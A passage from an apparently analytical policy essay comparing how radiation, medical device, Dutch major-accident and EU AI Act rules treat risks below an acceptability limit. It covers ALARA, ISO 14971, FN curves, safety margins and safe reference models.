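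Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists wants the NRC to improve ALARA. Lyman told McDermott that some people wrongly believe it requires the lowest possible dose at any cost, when it allows trade-offs. Lyman also warned that parts of the proposal would raise the doses that licensees may cause, and the higher constraint on emissions is a clear example. A higher permitted dose does not mean that anyone will receive it, but the NRC's reassurance that the limits are unchanged does not address Lyman's warning.

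The NRC expects the whole rule to save industry about $9.5 million a year and regulators about $1 million. At $5,200 per person-rem, an extra 2,000 person-rem a year would cancel those savings, and would cause about one death a year under the linear model. Doses would rise by that much if 100,000 workers each received 20 mrem a year more than they do now. The estimate leaves out benefits that the NRC could not quantify, which might include faster construction of reactors, so it doesn't settle whether the rule is worthwhile. But the quantified savings are surprisingly small for a duty that the NRC blames for sometimes great economic costs.

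### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA, as McDermott reported, so researchers could compare doses at its sites before and after the change. They would need to account for the amount and type of work, because a year of heavy dismantling raises doses under any rule. Dose per task would be a better measure than average dose. Researchers could also count the workers above 0.5 or 2 rem to see whether a few people were receiving much higher doses while the average barely changed.

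Evidence that plants had stopped buying measures that cost $1,000 or $2,000 per person-rem avoided would support the critics. Higher doses alone would not, because doses will also rise if plants stop paying $20,000 to avoid a person-rem, and by the NRC's valuation they should. To distinguish the two cases, researchers would need records of the measures that licensees considered and rejected, with their costs. For new reactors, they could compare the shielding in designs from before and after the change. If licensees kept adopting the cheap measures without being required to, the NRC and the industry would have been right about the other incentives.

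The proposal would make some of this evidence harder to collect. The NRC would introduce a threshold for reporting workers' monitored doses, and licensees whose emissions stayed below 25 mrem would keep their data for inspectors instead of reporting them every year. States that license radioactive materials under agreements with the NRC would also have to remove ALARA from their own rules. If some states could keep it, researchers could compare similar hospitals and factories on either side of a state border.

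## European medical device rules without a lower boundary

The NRC wants to end the duty to reduce radiation doses that are already under the limit. European medical device rules did the opposite in 2012, when they began requiring manufacturers to reduce even negligible risks. Within about two years, the organisations that certify devices had worked out an approach with industry that again let manufacturers stop reducing risks, and a new law in 2017 gave that approach some support.

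A manufacturer needs a certificate to sell any medical device in the EU except the simplest ones. The certificate comes from a notified body, an organisation (usually a private company) that a national government has approved to issue them. Most manufacturers organise their safety work around ISO 14971, an international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. If a manufacturer follows a standard that the EU has officially recognised, authorities assume that the device meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is called a presumption of conformity.

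### Negligible risks in ISO 14971

The first edition adopted the British regions. The American version, AAMI (2000), has a chart showing all three. In the broadly acceptable region, risk control "need not be actively pursued". For each hazard, the manufacturer first asked whether the risk was already so low that risk control need not be considered. If so, the manufacturer took no further steps for that hazard.

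The second edition (2007) kept the idea and called such risks negligible or insignificant. Malaysia adopted that edition word for word, and *Medical devices* (Department of Standards Malaysia, 2009) describes a negligible risk as comparable with the everyday risks that people tolerate. Manufacturers did not have to look for ways to reduce a negligible risk. They might need to reduce a risk just above that level, but only if this was easy. They should normally reduce a risk near the top of the acceptable range, even at considerable cost. They could also take economics into account, for instance by not duplicating every critical component of a defibrillator.

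HSE had put a number on its lower boundary, but ISO 14971 left the choice to each manufacturer. The advice about regions was optional, and the mandatory part of the standard only required manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk and to reduce risks that did not meet them. Some of the sample charts had just two regions, acceptable and unacceptable. On such a chart, the lower boundary B equals the upper limit L, so a manufacturer kept all of its headroom under a limit it had chosen itself. The choice was not completely free, because the standard told manufacturers to consider the state of the art, meaning generally accepted good practice.

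### The 2012 European annex

Three EU directives from the 1990s governed medical devices and required manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible". In November 2010 the European Commission formally objected that ISO 14971 and several other standards did not fully match the directives. An international review had confirmed ISO 14971 by a broad majority only a month earlier, according to the Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014).

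The European standards organisation CEN left the requirements of the standard alone and added new annexes, one for each directive, that listed where it fell short of the law. The annex for ordinary medical devices, printed in SIST's *Medical devices* (2012), the Slovenian edition, contains seven "content deviations". Four of them bear on where a manufacturer may stop:

- ISO 14971 let manufacturers discard negligible risks, but the directive required them to reduce all risks, "regardless of their dimension".
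- Manufacturers could not apply their own criteria of acceptability before they had reduced each risk as far as possible and weighed all the risks against the device's benefits.
- They could not use the economic part of ALARP as a reason to stop.
- They could not stop once a safer design or a protective device had brought the risk down to an acceptable level. They had to apply the remaining types of control too, unless these would not improve safety.

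Manufacturers also had to compare each individual risk with the benefit, and could no longer count the information they gave users as a risk reduction.

The annex made two changes that are easily confused. It removed the lower boundary, which reduced the restored share of headroom to zero. It also removed cost as a consideration, which changed r from the lowest reasonably practicable risk to the lowest technically possible one, and that may be much lower. Employers under the British 1974 Act can still argue that a precaution is grossly disproportionate to the risk, but device manufacturers had lost that defence for all risks, large or small.

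*ISO 14971:2012 (Anhang ZA)*, by the German consultancy Johner Institut, explains that manufacturers could still accept risks below a certain level, but only after reducing them. Previously, they could leave risks below a threshold alone. The two rules may have the same effect for a dangerous device, but only the earlier rule let manufacturers ignore a risk that was negligible from the start.

The ban on considering cost was open to challenge. Since 1993, the main directive had included a recital stating that duties to reduce risk had to take account of "technical and economical considerations" compatible with a high level of protection. A recital is an introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles. "As far as possible" is vague enough to need interpreting, so CEN's statement that the directive left no room for economics was at least too strong.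 However, the recital contains nothing about ignoring small risks, and the first two deviations were harder to dispute.

### How the notified bodies responded

At first the notified bodies seemed ready to enforce the strict reading. In April 2013 their European association, TEAM-NB, announced the questions that auditors would ask. According to its *EN ISO 14971:2012* (2013), manufacturers would have to show that they had reduced risks "as much as possible" and had weighed every risk against the benefit. They would also have to present plans for older devices still on sale. In *ISO 14971*, the certification body LRQA advised manufacturers where they might need to reassess their earlier interpretations.

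Eighteen months later the position was much less strict. The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group had set up a working party with industry, and twelve of its eighteen members came from manufacturers or their trade associations. The working party feared that under a strict reading, manufacturers would not know when they could stop reducing risks and put a product on sale, and that some patients might no longer be able to afford the devices.

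Its solution was to assume that "risk" in the directives meant "unacceptable risk" in ISO 14971, so manufacturers had to reduce only unacceptable risks as far as possible. If death or a serious deterioration in health was unlikely, they were to consider the risk acceptable. Otherwise they had to reduce it, but could choose an end-point, such as compliance with a recognised standard for that type of device. If no such standard existed, they could base their criteria on past data, best medical practice and the state of the art.

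This interpretation reads a lot into one word. The annex had told manufacturers not to apply acceptability criteria before reducing risks, but the working party let those criteria decide which risks the duty covered. The resulting region was also larger than the old negligible region. Suppose an adhesive electrode gives one patient in twenty a mild rash. That risk is not negligible, but it passes the test because a mild rash is not a serious deterioration in health. The manufacturer would have to consider it only later, when weighing the device's combined risks against its benefits.

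The working party conceded that economic considerations would always be relevant, but said manufacturers must not trade safety off against business interests. It asked manufacturers to document their end-points but did not explain how to tell a legitimate economic consideration from a business interest.

Manufacturers had to record every hazard, its estimated risk and any control measures in a file for the auditor, even when the risk was trivial, but they could then leave an acceptable risk as it was. Under HSE's 1992 diagram, by contrast, operators could skip the paperwork for trivial risks but still had a duty to reduce them.

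In 2013 auditors were going to ask whether manufacturers had reduced risks as much as possible. In 2014 the working party wanted them to ask instead whether manufacturers had reduced risks to an acceptable level, as its own paper used the term. The paper was non-binding guidance, and the Commission never accepted it. But a manufacturer needs its certificate from a notified body, so a boundary that notified bodies recognise can matter more to it than one in the directive.

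### "As far as possible" in the 2017 Regulation

The EU replaced the directives for ordinary and implantable devices with the Medical Device Regulation, 2017/745, which has applied since May 2021. Annex I keeps the requirement to reduce risks "as far as possible" and defines this as reducing them as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio".

The definition has a different effect on large and small risks, which some algebra makes visible. Let b be a device's total health benefit and R its total risk, measured on the same scale. A safeguard removes an amount Δ of the risk but makes the device work less well, which costs an amount β of the benefit. The ratio does not get worse as long as

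(b − β) / (R − Δ) ≥ b / R, which simplifies to β / b ≤ Δ / R.

The share of benefit lost must not exceed the share of risk removed. If a hazard accounts for 30% of a device's risk, the manufacturer has to eliminate it even if doing so reduces the benefit by up to 30%. If a hazard accounts for 0.1% of the risk, the manufacturer can leave it in place if eliminating it would reduce the benefit by more than 0.1%. An extra alarm that slightly distracts nurses, or a guard that makes a device a little harder to clean, could easily reduce the benefit by that much. So the Regulation has no lower boundary, but the smaller a risk is, the smaller the loss of benefit needed to justify leaving it alone.

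A manufacturer must still adopt any safeguard that has no drawback for patients or users, however small the risk. In this respect the definition differs from the old negligible region, where a manufacturer did not have to look for safeguards.

The formula can give bad results if applied too literally. For example, if a device has 1,000 units of benefit and 10 of risk, a safeguard that removes 200 units of benefit and 3 of risk improves the ratio from 100 to about 114 but leaves patients far worse off. Notified bodies presumably treat the ratio as a matter of judgement, and the 2007 edition of ISO 14971 already said there was no standard way to estimate benefit.

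The definition does not mention cost. Manufacturers might argue that an expensive safeguard raises the price and keeps the device from patients who need it. This argument works only if benefit includes public health, so that patients who go without the device count as a loss. Otherwise, if a tenth of customers stop buying, the device does a tenth less good and a tenth less harm, and its benefit-risk ratio stays the same. The third edition of ISO 14971, published in 2019, includes public health in its definition of benefit, so manufacturers could cite it. A recital in the EU's companion regulation on laboratory tests refers to the state of the art in medicine when explaining "as far as possible", but leaves out the economic considerations that the 1993 recital had included.

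The Regulation also requires manufacturers to manage each hazard until they can judge the remaining risk acceptable, wording the EU later reused in its AI Act. This makes the acceptability judgement a legal requirement, in addition to the duty to reduce risks as far as possible.

### The 2019 standard and later changes

Jos van Vroonhoven of Philips, a member of the 2014 working party, led the international group that revised ISO 14971. The 2019 edition allows a manufacturer to use any of three approaches in its policy on acceptable risk: ALARP, ALARA, or reducing risk as far as possible without harming the benefit-risk ratio (note quoted in Outsourced Pharma, 2020). The standard is used worldwide, but a manufacturer selling in Europe has to choose the third approach.

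*Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971* (van Vroonhoven, 2022) reports that the standard no longer deviates in content from the Regulation. It includes a sample risk chart with a region for "insignificant or negligible risk". An earlier version, *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, explains that manufacturers must control a risk only if they do not judge it acceptable. As written, this is close to the position that the 2012 annex rejected, but the manufacturer's criteria must now incorporate the duty to reduce risks as far as possible, with end-points taken from standards or local law where these exist.

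A European amendment in 2021 made that condition explicit. BSI's *European standard for risk management of medical devices is amended* explains that a manufacturer's criteria must comply with the Regulation's safety requirements. NAMSA's *Risk Management for MDR* points out that the amendment does not cover the Regulation's first two requirements, the second of which defines "as far as possible". A manufacturer can therefore follow ISO 14971 fully and still have to show separately that it has reduced its risks far enough.

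The end-points help it do so. Van Vroonhoven writes that if a device complies with the standard for its type, one can infer that the corresponding risks are acceptable unless there is objective evidence to the contrary. That is a presumptive boundary, but it depends on good practice instead of a level of risk, and it will move when the standard changes.

Unlike its predecessor, the revised standard always requires a manufacturer to weigh the combined remaining risk against the device's benefits. If a device has fifty hazards, each with a 1 in a million chance of causing serious harm per use, a manufacturer might call each risk negligible, but together they amount to about a 1 in 20,000 chance of serious harm per use.

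Some in the industry still dislike the European wording. *Managing risk for medical devices* (2025), from ICON, a company that runs clinical trials, calls "as low as possible" a misleading interpretation of accepted risk concepts. It contrasts the phrase with an old heart valve standard that required manufacturers to bring each risk down to a broadly acceptable level or, if that was not feasible, make it ALARP. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to simplify both device regulations (*Proposal for a REGULATION OF THE EUROPEAN PARLIAMENT AND OF THE COUNCIL*, 2025). The amendments need the agreement of the Parliament and the member states.

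### A scratched finger under each rule

A home blood pressure monitor might have a battery cover with a slightly rough edge. The manufacturer sells a million monitors and expects ten of them to scratch somebody's finger, so it rates the risk as negligible. Smoothing the mould would cost a one-off €500 and prevent five of the scratches, at €100 per scratch prevented. Fitting a soft-rimmed cover instead would cost €2 per monitor and prevent all ten, at €200,000 per scratch prevented. Neither change would affect how well the monitor works.

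| Rule | Smoother mould (€500) | Soft-rimmed cover (€2 million) |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971, 2000 and 2007 editions | Optional | Optional |
| 2012 European annex | Required | Required |
| 2014 consensus paper | Optional, but record the risk | Optional, but record the risk |
| 2017 Regulation, read literally | Required | Required |
| 2017 Regulation, with a device standard as end-point | Optional if the cover meets the standard | Optional if the cover meets the standard |

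The sensible answer is surely to smooth the mould and leave out the soft rim, but no row gives it. The two old editions and the consensus paper require neither measure, while the annex and the Regulation read literally require both. A cost-benefit test would easily distinguish the two measures. The 2007 edition came close, since it called for easy reductions in risks just above the negligible level, but not in risks just below it.

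The result changes if the soft rim sometimes lets the batteries work loose, causing a few wrong readings. If scratches make up 0.1% of the monitor's total risk, then under a literal reading of the Regulation the manufacturer need not add the rim once the wrong readings reduce the benefit by more than 0.1%. An engineer who wants to avoid an expensive change that addresses a trivial risk will therefore look for side effects. Since most changes to a device have some, the benefit-risk test often lets manufacturers stop reducing risk even though the formal restored share is zero.

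### Safer devices or longer files

The notified bodies' papers of 2013 and 2014 and van Vroonhoven's 2019 account contain no injury figures, so they do not show whether the stricter rule made devices safer. They also do not show that manufacturers moved effort from serious hazards to trivial ones. The working party predicted that patients might lose access to devices, but gave no example.

The 2012 annex seems likely, at least in theory, to add some work on trivial hazards. If a device has 200 negligible risks and an engineer needs two hours to write a benefit-risk analysis for each, the extra work comes to 400 hours, or ten working weeks. Whether the engineer would otherwise have used that time to prevent serious accidents depends on the firm. The analyses might also reveal a hazard that somebody had wrongly rated as negligible.

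The annex's effect would be hard to measure by comparing Europe with other markets. The 2007 edition continued to apply elsewhere without the annex, but many manufacturers sell the same design everywhere, so an improvement made for European auditors would also reach American patients. The risk management files would be more informative. If manufacturers responded to the annex by changing designs, their files from 2013 should show new safeguards against hazards they had rated as negligible in 2011, rather than just more analysis of the same devices.

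## Dutch limits for accidents that kill many people

The Netherlands once had a lower boundary for individual risk a hundred times stricter than Britain's, but abandoned it because it was too hard to meet. Dutch policy also limits accidents that kill many people at once. A boundary for individual risk cannot limit these on its own, because a plant may expose each neighbour to a very low risk and still be able to kill a thousand of them in one accident. The Dutch limit becomes much stricter as the number of deaths grows, so it is an obvious starting point for a limit on global catastrophe.

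### Where the search for safety may stop

The policy began with liquefied petroleum gas (LPG), which Dutch filling stations began to sell widely in the 1970s. In 1978 a tank truck carrying flammable hydrocarbons exploded at Los Alfaques in Spain and killed more than 200 people, most of them Dutch. A Dutch government committee on LPG then faced a problem that any open-ended safety duty creates. If safety alone decided between the alternatives, the committee would always have to choose the safest one, which might be to have no LPG.

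Ale (2023), who worked on the policy from early on, recounts in *Third-Party Risk Policies in the Netherlands* that the committee's chairman asked whether the search for safer alternatives could stop somewhere. The committee decided that it could if the government set general limits on acceptable risk. The first Dutch limits therefore in effect set both the maximum acceptable risk and the point where the search could stop. Ale, Hartford and Slater (2021), in *Living with Legacy Risk*, suspect a similar motive behind Britain's lowest region. They think British officials worried that nobody could predict what ALARP would require of new nuclear stations, and probably feared that a court would overturn their plans.

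About 800 LPG stations exceeded the new limits. For lack of money, the authorities dealt with only 204 of them.

### The negligible level of 1989

In 1989 the government extended the approach to other hazards in *Premises for Risk Management*. It limited each person's yearly risk of death to 1 in a million from major accidents, from a chemical or from radiation, and to 1 in 100,000 from all of these together. Dutch policy also treated a yearly risk of 1 in 100 million from a single source as negligible. *Een verkenning van het begrip verwaarloosbaarheid, toegepast op straling* (van der Schaaf and Smetsers, 2020), a history of the concept for RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, confirms that no further reduction was necessary below that level.

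The Dutch upper limit for accidents, 1 in a million, was the same as Britain's lower boundary. At that level of risk, a British operator could expect inspectors to stop asking for more safety measures, while a Dutch operator was at the top of the permitted range. Both Dutch figures were a hundredth of the corresponding British figures for the public, so the largest restored share was again 1%.

The Dutch and HSE lower levels also had different purposes. *Risk assessment in the Netherlands* (Beroggi, Abbas and colleagues, 1997) reports that the policy required risks between the two Dutch levels to fall to the negligible level within a generation. HSE has never officially asked anyone to reach its lower boundary.

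The radiation figure shows how demanding this was. Dutch officials assumed a risk of death of 2.5% per sievert, so a negligible dose was 0.0004 mSv a year:

0.0000004 Sv × 2.5% per Sv = 0.00000001, or 1 in 100 million.

A single transatlantic flight gives a passenger about 200 times as much.

### Why the negligible level went

Van der Schaaf and Smetsers write that the goal proved unrealistic for radiation, and the government gave it up. The goal was also unrealistic for chemicals where the ground was heavily polluted or naturally contained high levels of them. Around 2008, Dutch soil policy replaced its risk-based targets with the concentrations found in relatively clean areas. These concentrations don't correspond to a fixed risk of death.

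The Dutch government seems to have dropped the negligible level for major accidents in the 1990s. It began applying its standards more flexibly in 1993, after debates in parliament and experience with particular sites. The Tweede Kamer's *Risico-normering vervoer gevaarlijke stoffen* (1996), a government memorandum to the lower house on transporting dangerous goods, summarises the new standards as an upper limit for individual risk and a guide value for large accidents, with no negligible level.

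The upper limit remained, with a duty to keep risk below it as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA). The External Safety Decree (Staatsblad, 2004) made the limit of 1 in a million binding for individual risk around hazardous sites. Authorities had to refuse permits that would put housing, schools or hospitals where the risk was higher. The Environment and Planning Act replaced the decree in 2024. *How safe is safe enough?* (Jongejan, 2008), a doctoral thesis on Dutch industrial and flood safety, reports that people often take ALARA to mean a continuous effort to reduce risk. Jongejan finds this broadly reasonable when technology improves or the public wants more safety, but argues that it would sometimes be reasonable to let risk rise.

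A lower boundary for radiation returned in 2003, when the government introduced a "secondary level" of 0.001 mSv a year for discharges to air or water and 0.01 mSv for external radiation. Below this level, licence holders are still responsible for applying ALARA, but the government does not treat it as a priority, so the boundary applies to enforcement. The two values are 2.5 and 25 times the old negligible dose, and van der Schaaf and Smetsers could not trace them to any level of risk. The higher value is a tenth of the level that ONR now proposes for people living near British nuclear sites.

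The Dutch experience is therefore a poor test of what happens when a regulator removes a lower boundary. If most sources could not reasonably get down to 1 in 100 million, the boundary never allowed them to stop reducing risk, so removing it did not add to their duties. The Dutch objected that the level was too demanding for operators, whereas the usual worry about lower boundaries is that they let operators stop reducing risk too early.

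### Whether risks rise to the limit

Without a negligible level, much depends on whether operators keep reducing risk below the upper limit. Ale and colleagues discuss the common claim that industries let risk rise to any limit. They compare risk limits with speed limits, which tempt some drivers to go at the maximum when they should slow down, but still reduce serious accidents overall. This is a good argument for having a limit, but it does not show that a limit is enough without a duty to reduce risk further.

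They also doubt that ALARA always reduces risk. Under social pressure, they argue, it may come to mean "as large as regulators allow", and then only a legal limit stops risk from rising. They give no measurements of either tendency. *Groepsrisico chemie sterk afgenomen* ("Group risk from chemicals sharply reduced"), an evaluation by the environment ministry (Ministerie van VROM) of the policy around major chemical sites, is some evidence against a general rise, although calculated risk can also fall because plants close or calculations improve. The evaluation was partly meant to encourage authorities and companies to prevent or limit breaches of the guide value, which is a more modest aim than reducing risk wherever reasonable.

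The government has also relaxed the upper limit because of cost. When gas extraction caused earthquakes in the province of Groningen, meeting the industrial limit would have meant demolishing and rebuilding houses, so the government instead used its limit for floods, 1 in 100,000.

### How societal risk curves work

Societal risk, which the Dutch call group risk, is the chance that one accident kills many people. Engineers usually draw it as an FN curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the value by ten.

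Suppose a plant could have two kinds of accident. A leak that kills 10 people has a frequency of 2 in a million a year, and an explosion that kills 100 has a frequency of 5 in 100 million a year. Both accidents kill at least 10 people, so F(10) is the sum of the two frequencies, 2.05 in a million. Only the explosion kills 100, so F(100) is 5 in 100 million. The curve drops to zero beyond 100 deaths.

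A regulator can then draw a straight line on the same chart and ask whether the curve stays below it. The Dutch line for a hazardous site is

F = 0.001 / N² per year.

The Dutch limit for group risk allows accidents with 10 or more deaths a frequency of up to 1 in 100,000 a year, and accidents with 100 or more deaths up to 1 in 10 million a year, so the plant in the example passes. The 1989 policy also set negligible levels. If the negligible level for group risk was also a hundredth of the limit, it was 0.00001/N², or 1 in 10 million a year for 10 or more deaths.

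The upper line was only a guide value, and authorities could depart from it if they gave reasons. It could still become a stopping point in practice. One local zoning plan involving a pipeline included only a limited justification of its group risk because the risk did not increase and stayed below the guide value. The line is still used for nuclear plants. According to *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026), it applies there to accidents that kill more than 10 people.

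### What the slope says about large accidents

The exponent of N sets the slope of the line. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a textbook chapter, calls a line with an exponent of 1 risk neutral, because an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. With an exponent of 2, as in the Dutch line, it must be a hundred times rarer. The usual reason for the steeper line is that a thousand deaths in one explosion disturb the public more than a thousand separate road deaths.

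In its 2001 framework, HSE gave a single point instead of a line. It regarded an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial installation as intolerable if its estimated frequency was above 1 in 5,000 a year. The table compares the Dutch line with a line of slope −1 through HSE's point. Expected deaths are calculated for an accident of exactly the given size at the permitted frequency.

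| Deaths (N) | Dutch line, yearly frequency | Expected deaths per year | Line through HSE's point, yearly frequency | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 1 in 2.5 million | 0.00002 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.000001 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 |

At 50 deaths, HSE's limit is 500 times the Dutch one. Yet Ale (2005), in *Tolerable or Acceptable*, found that the two countries ended up with very similar land use and levels of risk, and warned that the same number can mean different things in different legal systems. Britain's ALARP duty may explain part of the similarity, since it should keep most plants far below HSE's limit, whereas the Netherlands relies more on the limit itself to keep risk down.

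### The objections of Evans and Verlander

Evans and Verlander (1997) argue in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that these lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions.

The unreasonable conclusions arise because a plant fails if, and only if, its curve crosses the line somewhere. For example, if the line is risk-neutral at 0.0001/N, the limit for 100 deaths is 1 in a million a year. A plant whose only possible accident kills 100 people and has a frequency of 1.1 in a million a year fails, with 0.00011 expected deaths a year. A second plant can have accidents of every size up to 1,000 deaths, and its curve stays just under the line, so it passes. Adding up F(N) for every N from 1 to 1,000 gives its expected deaths, which are about 0.00075 a year, nearly seven times as many as the first plant's.

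Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, illustrate the inconsistency with two systems, each with a limit of 1/N a year on the frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. One system has an accident that kills 10 people every ten years on average, and the other has an accident that kills 100 people every hundred years. Each is exactly at its limit, so together they should be exactly at a combined limit of 2/N. But the combined frequency of accidents with 10 or more deaths is 0.11 a year, only 55% of the 0.2 that the combined limit allows.

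The Dutch rule produces the opposite anomaly, because it sets the same limit for every site regardless of size. If the two systems shared one site with a limit of 1/N, their combined frequency of 0.11 would exceed the allowed 0.1, and the site would fail. The owner could pass by dividing the site in two, without making anybody safer.

Evans and Verlander would instead minimise expected disutility, or average harm. An analyst gives each size of accident a score for how bad it is, multiplies the score by the accident's frequency and adds up the results. The total for two systems is always the sum of their separate totals. Because the scores can rise faster than the number of deaths, the method can account for public aversion to disasters, so that aversion alone does not justify using FN lines.

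A better defence of the Dutch line is that it is only a guide value. An inconsistent test does less damage as a starting point for discussion than as the rule that decides a permit. According to Ale and colleagues, HSE also preferred judgement to fixed limits for societal risk.

Jongejan defends societal criteria as a way to spend safety money efficiently, but thinks they should differ where reducing risk is unusually cheap or expensive. Jongejan thus partly agrees with the critics, because the Dutch developed their line for LPG stations and then applied it to all major-hazard sites. Jongejan also notes that Dutch cost-benefit analyses of flood defences value deaths in proportion to their number, so the government gives extra weight to high death tolls in industrial accidents but not in floods.

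### Extending the lines to eight billion deaths

Anyone can put the world's population into these formulas. For an accident that kills eight billion people, the Dutch line gives

0.001 / (8,000,000,000)² ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻²³ a year.

That is one such accident in more than four trillion times the age of the universe. The line of slope −1 through HSE's point gives

(1 / 5,000) × (50 / 8,000,000,000) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹² a year,

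or one in about 800 billion years. The two lines differ by a factor of 500 at 50 deaths and 80 billion at eight billion deaths.

A comparison of three official starting points shows that most of that gap comes from the slope. The third of these is the upper level for British nuclear sites, which is 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents with 100 or more deaths.

| Starting point | Yearly limit for 8 billion deaths, slope −1 | Yearly limit for 8 billion deaths, slope −2 |
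|---|---|---|
| Dutch line at 10 deaths | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁻²³ |
| HSE's point at 50 deaths | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² | 7.8 × 10⁻²¹ |
| British nuclear level at 100 deaths | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.6 × 10⁻²¹ |

The choice of starting point changes the answer by a factor of 100 to 500 if the slope is fixed, and the choice of slope changes it by a factor of at least 80 million if the starting point is fixed. Using expected disutility does not remove this problem, because someone still has to decide whether killing everyone is eight billion times as bad as killing one person or far worse than that. The British boundary for individual risk gives another answer. An accident that killed everyone with a frequency of 1 in a million a year would be in the broadly acceptable region, because each person's risk would be exactly at the boundary.

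The lines were not meant for such numbers. For the transport standards, officials estimated the risk at about 3,000 places in the Netherlands and chose a level that few of them exceeded. In the Tweede Kamer memorandum, the government calls this choice pragmatic and not a matter of principle. Choosing a level that keeps the number of problem sites manageable is reasonable for road tankers, but it does not show how much risk of human extinction anyone should accept. The Dutch site line also applies to each site separately, so it does not limit the total risk from all sources.

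No one could show that an activity met the stricter figures, either. Suppose there is a 1 in a million chance that the safety analysis is seriously wrong and, if it is, the true frequency is 1 in a million a year. That possibility alone adds 10⁻¹² a year to the expected frequency, about 60 billion times what the Dutch line allows. Curves built for industrial sites therefore yield no single usable figure for global catastrophe, and anyone who proposes a limit for AI catastrophe has to defend the number on other grounds.

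## What current AI safety rules require at low levels of risk

The Dutch committee on LPG wanted general risk limits so that the search for safer alternatives could stop somewhere. Most current rules for advanced AI also let developers stop. They draw one line between acceptable and unacceptable risk, with no tolerable region where a developer must keep looking for improvements. A developer above the line has to add safeguards or withhold its model. Below the line it has usually done enough, and a better safeguard may then let it release a more capable model or reach more people. Some duties continue at every level of risk, but most of these require monitoring the risk rather than reducing it further.

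### What brings a model under the European rules

The EU's AI Act treats general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, separately from AI systems for particular high-risk uses. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, which are large-scale risks from the most advanced capabilities. They must also report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. These duties began on 2 August 2025, according to *How to Comply with the AI Act* (2025), a guide from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. Mills reports in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (2026) that a year later the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, gained the power to enforce them.

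The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations. Koessler and colleagues call training compute a very imperfect proxy for risk, useful only as a first filter. If a model's training compute is below the threshold, its provider has no systemic-risk duties for it, however dangerous it is, unless the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk.

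The independent experts who led the drafting of the European guidance on these duties assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have them, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*. They warned that hundreds of models may pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and asked the Commission to make clear that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

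A boundary set relative to the frontier rises as AI improves. One of this year's best models may be below it in two years, although people could still do the same harm with it. The old model would add little risk only if attackers could misuse better models just as easily. The usual defence of such a boundary depends on this, but if developers have fitted the better models with strong safeguards, an attacker may prefer the old one.

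### Acceptable risk in the Code of Practice

Providers can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the Act. The Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Its safety chapter lets signatories decide how much risk is acceptable, as long as they explain their criteria in advance.

For four risks, those criteria must include measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. The four are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

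The company then identifies and analyses the risks and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. Once the risks are acceptable, it may stop adding safeguards and go ahead with developing, selling or using the model, but not before. The restored share is 100%, however low the achievable risk is.

Parts of the Code could support a stricter reading. Companies must put "appropriate" safeguards in place throughout a model's life, and according to a recital, appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art. On that reading, a company would have to adopt a new safeguard once it became state of the art, much as British duty holders must follow good practice even when the risk is low. But the Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose of the measure, and the purpose of the safeguards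 is to ensure that risks are acceptable. If the risks are already acceptable, a company can argue that no further safeguard is necessary.

The state of the art has a clearer effect on measurement. Companies must use at least state-of-the-art methods to evaluate their models and estimate risks, and must review their whole safety framework at least once a year. If a better test shows that a risk is higher than a company thought, the company must act. This puts some continuing pressure on developers, but only when their estimates turn out to be wrong, so a company whose estimate was right all along never has to make its models safer.

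### What a safety margin changes

The Code also requires companies to include a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for the model becoming more capable after the assessment, for tests that missed some of its capabilities, and for people bypassing the safeguards.

Suppose a company could measure its risk on a single scale, with an acceptable limit of 100 and a lowest reasonably practicable risk of 10. Without a margin, it can stop at 100, which leaves 90 points of risk that it could practicably remove. With a margin of 30, it has to get its estimate down to 70, which leaves 60 points, or 67% of the original amount. The company still has no reason to go from 70 to 10.

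The real gain may be smaller than that. The margin exists because companies are likely to underestimate the risk. If a company's true risk is 100 when its estimate is 70, the margin has only corrected the error and removed no headroom. This is a good reason to have a margin, but a margin can't replace a continuing duty.

### Lighter scrutiny for similar models

The Code sets a second threshold, for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. This "safe reference model" must have completed the Code's full assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. The company must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which CSET lists among the models with systemic risk, could therefore serve as references for their developers even though neither had to pass the Code's assessment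 before release.

A new model qualifies for a given risk if the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm. It must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks and have no known differences from that model that materially increase the risk. The company may disregard small gains in capability that don't materially add to the risk.

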